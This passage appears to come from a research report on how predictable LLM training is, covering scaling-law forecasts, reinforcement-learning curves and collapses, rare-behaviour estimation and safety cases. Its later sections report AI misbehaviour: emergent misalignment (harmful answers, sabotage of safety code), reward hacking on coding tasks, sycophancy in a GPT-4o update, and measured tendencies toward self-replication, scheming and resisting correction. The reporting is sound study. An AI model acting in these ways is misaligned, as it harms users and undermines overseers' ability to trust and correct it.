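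A smooth measure may also be the wrong one for the purpose. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so someone who needs correct sums will care about the score that counts only fully correct answers, even though that score jumps.

### Jumps that remain under a continuous measure

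Some abilities do seem to appear suddenly. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on ten tasks, such as binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network. On six of them, the loss barely improved over a wide range of compute and then fell rapidly. The scoring rule can't explain this sudden drop, because the loss is a continuous measure.

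The models were learning during the plateau. Before the loss dropped, Naidu and colleagues could already read intermediate results, such as the carry digits in addition, from the models' internal values. When they erased the carry information from a fully trained model, its loss on 16-bit addition rose from less than a billionth to 0.03. Erasing a random direction of the same kind had almost no effect.

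Each of these models learned a single task, whereas a large language model learns many at once. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a hypothesis that would reconcile sudden abilities with smooth scaling laws. If a model learns thousands of skills, each abruptly but at different times, the small drops in loss add up to a smooth curve.

Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed and tests them on adding longer numbers than they saw in training. It scores them by the largest penalty on any token in the answer, to avoid an all-or-nothing score, but the results still fall into two clusters. The average over such seeds could therefore rise smoothly with model size even if hardly any individual model scored near it.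 *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly* confirms the effect of seeds in Pythia, a family of open language models, and finds that the training step at which an ability appears is also random. If a company trains its largest model only once, even a perfect forecast could give only the probability that the model will have such an ability.

### Why wrong answers make multiple-choice scores hard to forecast

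Many standard benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and their scores are surprisingly hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to the probabilities that models assign to the wrong answers.

The usual software rescales the model's probabilities for the listed answers so that they add up to 1, and marks the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability. Suppose the correct answer to a question with four options has a probability of 0.4. The model gets the question right if the other three have 0.2 each but wrong if one of them has 0.6, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

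A model can even get worse at a question while its loss on the correct answer falls. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.001 and the wrong one 0.0005. A larger model raises these to 0.01 and 0.02. The right answer is now ten times as likely, but when the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, its share falls from 67% to 33%.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each question's result followed compute in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, this was true of only 40%, and accuracy followed compute even less closely. The errors don't cancel over a whole benchmark, because shifting probability between two wrong answers matters only if one of them can overtake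 the right one.

This limits how well the remedy from the 2023 paper works. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, is continuous, but it did little to restore the lost correlation because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation covers only multiple-choice tests, not tasks such as writing a program. Developers also can't yet use it to forecast performance. The probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. It is still unclear whether anyone can extrapolate the wrong answers' probabilities for each question.

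### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

Several studies have found that models with the same pretraining loss tend to do about equally well on downstream tasks, even if one is larger and the other was trained for longer (reviewed in Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*). For example, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts almost the same loss for a model with 1 billion parameters and 167 billion training tokens as for one with 9 billion parameters and 19 billion tokens. If both learned from the same kind of text, they should get similar scores.

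In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore defined emergence by loss instead of model size. On MMLU and C-Eval, scores improved noticeably only once the loss fell below a threshold. They found the same turning point when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer or with the Brier score. A developer can forecast when the loss will reach a known threshold, but someone first has to train models past the threshold to find it.

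The rule also depends on the data. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models did much better on the test even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, the group that looked better switched when the researchers changed the text used to measure loss. So equal loss is good evidence of similar ability only for models trained on the same data, and even then post-training can make them perform very differently.

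### Do 39% of tasks scale predictably, or most of them?

Two studies from 2025 seem to give opposite answers. In one, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from earlier work by Gadre and colleagues. They called a task predictable if its score was close to a straight-line function of some simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) were predictable. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, had no trend, or jumped.

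Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers set up the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second set of models, and three tasks had different trends in the two sets. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results, which used fewer answer options per question, but followed a clean curve in the second set. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, had no trend in the second set because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

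Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran their own experiments at Apple. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. When every model had 20 training tokens per parameter, one formula described the accuracy $Q$ well:

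$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ come from a separate fit for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero.

This smooth law can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model reaches 20% at $10^{21}$ FLOP and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Each tenfold increase in compute then has the following effect:

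| Compute (FLOP) | $10^{18}$ | $10^{19}$ | $10^{20}$ | $10^{21}$ | $10^{22}$ | $10^{23}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.2% | 2% | 8% | 20% | 36% | 53% |

Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why the law has this form, but the 20-token example suggests one reason. If the average loss on an answer's $n$ tokens is $\ell$, the chance of producing the whole answer correctly is $e^{-n\ell}$, so $-\ln Q=n\ell$. If $\ell$ falls as a power of compute, $-\ln Q$ does too. This can't be the full explanation, because a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty and many benchmarks are multiple choice.

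The formula was fitted to runs with up to $6\times10^{21}$ FLOP, then tested by predicting the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

| Benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Error relative to the score |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| LBPP (harder programs) | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 3.0 | 3.7% |
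| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| All 12 benchmarks | 2.0 | 4.7% |

The two groups of researchers mostly asked different questions. Lourie and colleagues asked whether loss predicts scores on a wide range of tasks, using models that other teams had trained. Krajewski and colleagues asked whether compute predicts scores on a few well-known benchmarks within one carefully controlled family of models. They also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance when fitting the formula. An S-shaped curve could count as predictable in their study, while Lourie and colleagues classed such curves as "breakthrough" because they are hard to extrapolate from the flat part.

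There is still some disagreement about how reliable downstream forecasts are, but Krajewski and colleagues' results support caution. When they trained models only on C4, scores on mathematics and coding stayed at chance, although the formula worked for eight other tasks. They also report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. Below that amount, a developer can't tell whether flat scores are about to rise.

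### Forecasting in two steps

A developer whose small models all score near chance on a benchmark can try to predict a larger model's score in two steps. The developer first predicts a smoother quantity from training compute, such as the loss on the correct answers, and then predicts the score from that quantity, usually with an S-shaped curve. Meta forecast Llama 3's benchmark scores this way.

Marin did the same for its Delphi models on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a page for one of the smaller models, reports that scores stay near chance below about $10^{21}$ FLOP. Marin forecast Delphi's loss from runs of at most $3\times10^{20}$ FLOP, so the accuracy of those runs would have been almost useless for extrapolation. Marin instead extrapolated the log probabilities of the answer options on multiple-choice tests, and the loss per byte of the reference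 answers on the other tests.

For the second step, Marin fitted the S-shaped curve to models from outside the Delphi family, following *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), which uses existing models from many sources instead of new training runs. The forecast therefore assumes that a given loss on the answers means the same accuracy in a Delphi model as in other developers' models. Marin's page gives no error for the three benchmark forecasts, and we can infer little about their accuracy from the accuracy of its loss forecast.

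A small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in the predicted score. Suppose the score rises from 12% to 88% as the loss on the answers falls from 1.2 to 0.8. Halfway up this curve, an error of 0.02 in the loss changes the predicted score by 5 percentage points. Where the score is 2%, the same error changes it by about a third of a percentage point, so an early forecast can look accurate just because the curve is flat there.

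Krajewski and colleagues found that these errors add up. Their average error was 1.5 points when they predicted scores directly from compute, and 4.4 and 4.7 points with two versions of the two-step method. The direct method needs small models that already score above chance, so these results don't show that Marin chose badly.

A more flexible second step may help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast scores and reports an average error of 2.0 points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve. The network picked the better of two competing configurations 77% of the time, up from about 64%, but was still wrong in nearly one choice out of four.

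### What scores can a given amount of compute reach?

People outside a company may know roughly how much compute a model used but little about its recipe. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what such people can expect. They gathered scores for about 7,000 models, most of them post-trained, and estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. For $10^{24}$ FLOP, about half the compute of the largest K2-Horizon model's main pretraining, these near-best scores were:

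| Benchmark | Near-best score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 56% |
| MATH level 5 (hard mathematics) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

This upper limit was easier to predict than the score of a particular model. It rose steadily with compute, whereas pretrained models without post-training often scored lower than others trained with less compute. Zhang and colleagues fitted the limit to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, usually about three months later. They intended 2% of models to exceed the limit, and the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks. Limits fitted to models released by early 2025 also mostly held for models released up to March 2026.

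Mathematics was the main exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated near-best score on MATH level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens uses about $10^{24}$ FLOP, so the figure of 54% in the table is probably far too low for recent models. Better training methods had raised the limit, which a curve based only on compute can't predict.

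### Which abilities can developers forecast, and how far ahead?

Developers can forecast benchmark scores most accurately when the benchmark already exists, the training recipe is fixed, and their small models score clearly above chance. Krajewski and colleagues' results suggest an error of a few percentage points when extrapolating to up to about seven times the compute. Their largest models used roughly a fiftieth of the compute of K2-Horizon's main pretraining, so the results don't show that forecasts for a frontier run would be as accurate.

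Forecasts across large gaps in compute sometimes work. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, though it found that results on individual problems could get worse with scale before improving. Averages over many tasks are generally easier to predict than single tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, were fairly predictable from compute. But an average can hide a sudden change in a particular ability a developer is worried about.

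When every small model scores zero, developers have very little to extrapolate from. A model that solves 1% of problems of a given type has a 37% chance of solving none in a test of 100, so developers can't easily distinguish it from a model that will never solve any. The loss on reference answers can help, but only for tasks that have them. A long research project, for example, has many acceptable outcomes and no single text whose probability would measure progress.

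Forecasting is even harder when the test doesn't exist yet, because the second step needs existing models' scores on that test to connect the loss to the ability. Developers could still predict the model's loss, and if the new test resembled an old one, they could guess that its scores would follow a similar curve. But that guess would be a weak basis for a forecast, because Lourie and colleagues found that even changing the number of answer options may be enough to alter the trend.

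People also find new ways to use models after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. A forecast based on the earlier prompts would have been too low, even with a perfect prediction of the loss. According to the report, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

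## Is the training that follows pretraining predictable?

Even after a developer has forecast a pretrained model's loss and benchmark scores, post-training changes what the model can do and how it behaves. Researchers can now predict fairly well how reinforcement learning will raise scores on the kind of task it trains, provided the run stays stable. They are much worse at predicting when a run will collapse or what else the training will teach the model.

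### How reinforcement learning updates a model

In a typical run, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program or another model scores each one. The training software then compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This number is called the advantage. The update makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The right answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

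Pretraining uses a fixed dataset, but in the training that follows, the model learns from text it generates itself. Any change in the model also changes the text it learns from next, so a small fault can reinforce itself.

### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this kind of training, mostly on mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems, measured the share of attempts at them that succeeded (the pass rate), and fitted the formula

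$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the initial pass rate, and $A$ is now the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve with a ceiling of 0.645, fitted to the first 50,000 hours, closely matched the rest. The method also worked for a larger mixture-of-experts model, where they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000.

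The test was easier than it sounds, though. With the fitted values for the longest run ($C_{\text{mid}}=10{,}909$ and $B=1.70$), the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end. The predicted rise over the second half was therefore at most about 0.03, so guessing no change would also have been close.

The form of the curve mattered more. The team fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the first half of the run. When they left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, the estimated ceiling was 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves everything. When they left out the first 5,000, the estimate fell to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 with either cutoff.

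The S-curve also helps developers choose between recipes, because a recipe that learns quickly can have a lower ceiling. With a batch size of 768, the fitted curve reaches 93% of its total gain after 10,000 GPU-hours, compared with 46% for a batch size of 2,048, but its ceiling is 0.61 rather than 0.645. The difference is probably real, because three repeats of the first recipe gave ceilings that varied by no more than 0.015 either way. A developer who compared pass rates early on could easily have chosen the wrong batch size.

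### Do other runs follow the same curve?

Microsoft AI describes the gains of MAI-Thinking-1 as log-linear, meaning each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. Scores can't keep rising past 100%, but log-linear gains are compatible with an S-curve, whose middle is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a straight line because developers can't reliably identify the curve's ceiling until a run is long enough to approach it.

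Microsoft's trend also comes from a run that the team repeatedly repaired and improved, so it is not a forecast of what a fixed recipe would achieve. During this long run on science and mathematics, the team moved to newer versions of the pretrained model, raised the maximum answer length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, and restarted after several collapses.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both the straight line and the S-curve on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fitted each to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two were often almost indistinguishable, so a developer could not have told from the early results which to trust. After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a model trained on mathematics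 and some coding problems levelled off, as the S-curve predicts.

The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. Side effects on other subjects were even harder to predict. Training on the same mathematics data moved the scores of Qwen and Gemma, a Google model, in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

Other results are mixed too. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted the S-curve to results from a model that proves theorems, and the estimated ceiling varied by only 1.1% when the researchers left out half of the data points. But *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that in Craftax, a survival game, the best results for a given amount of compute did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training.

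Some runs also appear to be more predictable than their scores suggest. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that the useful part of the change in a model's weights lies mostly along a single direction. Extrapolating the early movement along this direction matched the results of full training on mathematics tests with as little as 15% of the training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found correlations of −0.93 to −0.99 between pretraining loss and the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. A good forecast of pretraining loss may therefore help predict performance after post-training, at least for models trained in the same way.

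### How runs collapse

All these curves describe runs that kept working. Khatri and colleagues began with a recipe that became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and another recipe, based on DeepSeek's method, failed after about 6,000. In both cases the model's answers had become so long that the software was cutting many of them off. Training usually became unstable when 10 to 15% of answers were cut off. In the 8-billion-parameter runs with the team's final recipe, that share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. The share of answers cut off is a more useful warning than the gradient norm was in K2-Horizon's pretraining, because developers can see it rising and act.

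#### Loss of variety

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it raises the probability of whatever already works. If entropy falls too far, which is called entropy collapse, the model's answers to a problem become nearly identical. They are then all right or all wrong, so the advantages are zero and learning stops.

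It happened to the smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, when the team applied its mathematics recipe to a late mid-training checkpoint, and performance got worse as well. According to *K2-Horizon*, the team solved the problem by alternating between mathematics and coding, training on each twice. Mathematics scores improved again after the coding stage. The change of task probably forced the model to vary its answers.

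Microsoft AI controls entropy automatically. Its algorithm limits how much an update can gain by making a token more likely. The limit starts at 2.5 times the token's probability when the model wrote the answer. Whenever entropy is below a target of 0.3, the algorithm raises the limit by 0.25, up to a maximum of 5, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rise faster. This worked better than rewarding entropy directly, which the K2 Team did for two of the five specialist models it trained from its largest model.

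Keeping entropy up doesn't guarantee a good result. Khatri and colleagues compared two runs with nearly identical entropy at each step, and the one with the larger batch performed much better. A narrower range of methods also doesn't always mean that a model solves fewer problems. In Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On several mathematics tests, the model then succeeded more often on its first attempt but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, its first-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its success rate with 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

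#### Mismatched software

Developers usually generate answers with one program and compute updates with another. The programs round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If the logarithms of these probabilities differ by 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, the probabilities of a 10,000-token answer differ by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Systematic errors like this can destabilise training, while random errors mostly cancel.

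Khatri and colleagues computed the output layer in 32 bits in both programs, which raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. In their final recipe, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped the larger one. A numerical error can therefore look like a limit on what a model can learn, and how much it matters depends on the rest of the recipe.

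Microsoft found a mismatch with a more abrupt effect. Its software generated answers by choosing only among the most likely tokens that together held 97% of the probability. If the training software also counted the excluded tokens, training could diverge within a few steps. The team fixed this by saving the list of allowed tokens and reusing it in training.

#### Unstable routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, these rounding differences can lead the two programs to use different experts for the same token. Microsoft therefore recorded which experts the model used when it wrote each answer and used the same ones in training, a method called routing replay.

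Reinforcement learning can also overload a few experts, because its data are much narrower than pretraining data. A strong penalty for uneven use would prevent this, but it slowed learning, so Microsoft applied it only in separate rounds of fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the company used a penalty one thousandth as large.

#### Restarting after a collapse

Going back to an earlier checkpoint often doesn't help. Microsoft found that some instabilities were already in the weights many steps before the collapse, much like the recurring spikes in K2-Horizon's pretraining. Several of Khatri and colleagues' runs diverged when they used a method called GSPO. Restarting from a stable checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for the mixture-of-experts one, and the team looked for a bug but found none.

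Microsoft returned to a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and fine-tuned it on about a million successful answers from the failed run. The new model learned most of the same skills without the damaged weights.

### Behaviour that nobody planned

Even a run that never collapses can teach a model things its developers didn't intend, because a score measures only part of what they want. When the K2-Horizon team trained its specialist for office work, the reward rose by 21 points, but about half of the gain came from avoiding penalties for faults such as badly formed commands. The team also gave its agents a GitHub login that mistakenly had access to its private repositories, where they could find the solutions to their tasks. Microsoft's model began mixing foreign words into its English reasoning as its answers grew longer, and Microsoft had to add a reward for staying in English.

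The best-known surprise came from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently learned to act like a malicious assistant, not just to write insecure code.

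Turner, Soligo and colleagues soon produced the effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice, in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples could reverse it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that reinforcement learning can cause it too. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks, then began to misbehave elsewhere, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the spread. Developers now know to look for the effect, but they still have to test for it after training, because no formula predicts how far behaviour learned from a given set of examples will spread.

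#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Similarly, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 unexpectedly made the model too agreeable. The model flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI later said that it had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The new model did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it released the model. This was a failure of measurement more than of forecasting, because the behaviour was common enough for a simple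 test to find.

Choosing what to reward is difficult even when developers are looking for a particular problem. When Microsoft AI checked its reward model, the safety scores correlated at only 0.29 with whether an answer complied with its safety policy.

### How much depends on the random seed?

Two runs with the same recipe can also produce different models, because the random seed changes details such as the order of the data. In pretraining, the effect on the loss is small. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.006 in the final loss of runs that differed only in their seed. That is about the size of Marin's forecasting error for its largest Delphi model, so a much more accurate forecast may not be possible unless larger runs vary less.

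The results of reinforcement learning can depend much more on the random seed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to early checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning could raise the model's score on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%. But for some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some seeds brought no improvement, and the reported scores exclude those failures. Khatri and colleagues' repeated runs agreed closely, but they started from a much more capable model and used a recipe chosen for its stability.

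### Estimating behaviour too rare to see in tests

Some behaviour is so rare that no practical test would show it. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test queries, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a billion queries would produce 3 million harmful answers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues get more information from a small sample of queries by estimating, for each one, the probability $p$ that the model responds in a particular harmful way. If the response is a specific piece of text, they can calculate $p$ by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, even if the model would almost never write it. They then use extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to estimate how high $p$ will be for the worst query in a much larger set.

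The method converts each probability into a score, $x=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. It assumes that among the worst queries, the share scoring above $x$ falls exponentially, as $e^{-(ax+b)}$, where $a$ and $b$ come from the test data. Among $n$ queries, about $n\,e^{-(ax+b)}$ should score above $x$. The worst query's score is roughly where this number equals 1, so $ax+b=\ln n$. Converting back to a probability gives

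$$-\ln p_{\max}=e^{b/a}\,n^{-1/a}$$

Each tenfold increase in queries therefore divides the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is $10^{-8}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The logarithm has halved, and if it keeps halving, the forecast is:

| Queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of harm | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 1% | 10% | 32% |

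Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly not produce the harmful response, but the worst query in a million would produce it about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power. The forecasts depend on real queries resembling the test queries, and they may not if users deliberately search for weaknesses. Developers also need to know which behaviour to measure, so the method would not have revealed emergent misalignment to someone who wasn't looking for it. The method needs the finished model, so it can help developers decide whether to release it but can't predict how a training run will turn out.

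### Do risky tendencies grow with scale?

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tried to forecast behaviour from smaller models instead. They trained 255 models on three datasets, with $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP each, and studied how the gap between two tests changes with compute. They divide the error on one test by the error on a baseline test and fit

$$\frac{E_{\text{test}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}}=\gamma\,C^{\Delta}$$

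where $\gamma$ reflects the initial gap. If the first test starts with the higher error, the gap narrows when $\Delta$ is negative and widens when it is positive.

On one dataset, the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61, while the loss on science and technology questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56. The ratio of the first loss to the second dropped from 1.29 to 1.03, which gives $\Delta\approx-0.05$. Other gaps widened as compute grew, with models falling further behind on Nigerian and Sri Lankan English relative to American English. The formula is unreliable for long extrapolations because it doesn't stop the ratio from falling below 1. With another 100 times the compute, it would put the humanities loss 17% below the science loss.

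The team also used 154 sets of questions about risky behaviour, which a language model had written for Anthropic, and measured the probability that each model assigned to the risky answers. Answers that favoured self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence became more likely with compute, but those that favoured scheming or resisting correction mostly did not. For each tenfold increase in compute, the probability of answers favouring scheming changed by −0.06 to +0.02 percentage points, and the probability of answers favouring resistance to correction fell by 0.03 to 0.39 points.

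This is mildly reassuring about pretraining, but it is weak evidence about frontier models. The largest model tested used about a twenty-thousandth of the compute of K2-Horizon's main pretraining, and choosing a risky answer to a written question is very different from taking the risky action. Held and colleagues also tested only pretrained models and left the effect of post-training to future work. The GPT-4o update and emergent misalignment both came from training after pretraining.

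## What can safety assurance rest on when training results are uncertain?

To claim that a new model is safe, a developer has to know roughly what it can do and how it will behave, but developers forecast both much less accurately than the loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on this problem, points out that loss falls predictably with more compute, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Developers therefore know that the next model will be better, but not which tasks it will be better at. The paper compares this to weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any single day.

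One of its examples is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues argue that predictable loss makes this kind of surprise more likely to matter. Predictable loss makes a larger model a fairly safe investment, so companies keep building larger ones, and the consequences of releasing them are hard to foresee.

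Better forecasts of known abilities would solve only part of the problem. A language model accepts any text, so an ability can stay unknown until someone happens to ask for it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-play, and players found inputs that made the model discuss any topic they liked.

### What has changed since 2022?

The claim about loss is now better supported. In 2022, most of the support came from curves that researchers had fitted to finished runs, but Marin has since published forecasts before the runs finished that were accurate to within 1%.

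The claim about abilities now needs qualifying, because some of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and developers can forecast scores on existing benchmarks to within a few points over modest increases in compute. But some abilities still appear abruptly when scored on a continuous scale, and whether they appear at all can depend on the random seed.

Ganguli and colleagues also thought that scaling laws were turning "artisanal trial-and-error" into predictable engineering. That fairly describes loss forecasts but not the rest of the work, since training the largest K2-Horizon model still required 40 rollbacks. Their paper concentrates on what happens as models grow, but several of the worst surprises since then, such as emergent misalignment and the withdrawn GPT-4o update, came from post-training. The biggest gap today is probably in predicting behaviour that nobody thought to test,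 more than scores on known tests.

### Design analysis and testing

Engineers can assure a bridge before anyone builds it. For a simple beam of length $L$ that carries an evenly spread load of $w$ per metre, the largest bending moment (the turning effect that the beam has to resist) is

$$M=\frac{wL^2}{8}$$

Doubling the span therefore quadruples the moment. The engineer compares the result with the known strength of steel and adds a margin. Aircraft designers calculate the loads on a wing in much the same way, and regulators require the structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service.

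The theory also makes the test more informative. Stress in the wing rises with the load, so a wing that survives one test at 1.5 times the expected load will survive every smaller load of the same kind. Requests to a language model have no such order. A model may refuse a blunt request for help with a weapon but answer it when it is worded differently, and testers have no theory for identifying the wording equivalent to the heaviest load.

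Developers can use design analysis for some parts of a model. With QK-norm in its usual form, for example, they can prove that no attention logit exceeds a certain size. This bound helps keep training stable, but they can't use it to predict whether the finished model will deceive its users.

For behaviour, the nearest equivalent to design analysis is an argument from how developers trained the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses one to support the claim that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, the specific processes it used for these models, and its assessment of the models themselves. It judges that the third reason, the closest to design analysis, makes such misalignment only "somewhat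 unlikely".

Together, the four reasons can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them only if they could fail separately. For example, a model that hid its aims well might look harmless in the assessment, and an earlier model that did the same would have given Anthropic false confidence in its past experience. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) checks this argument from outside Anthropic. The three reviewers work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their check was light because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it removed nothing.

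In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

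### What does a passed test support?

Without a theory that extends a test result to untested cases, developers have to fall back on statistics. Suppose a model fails in a share $p$ of its uses, and testers draw $n$ independent cases from the same mix as real use. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

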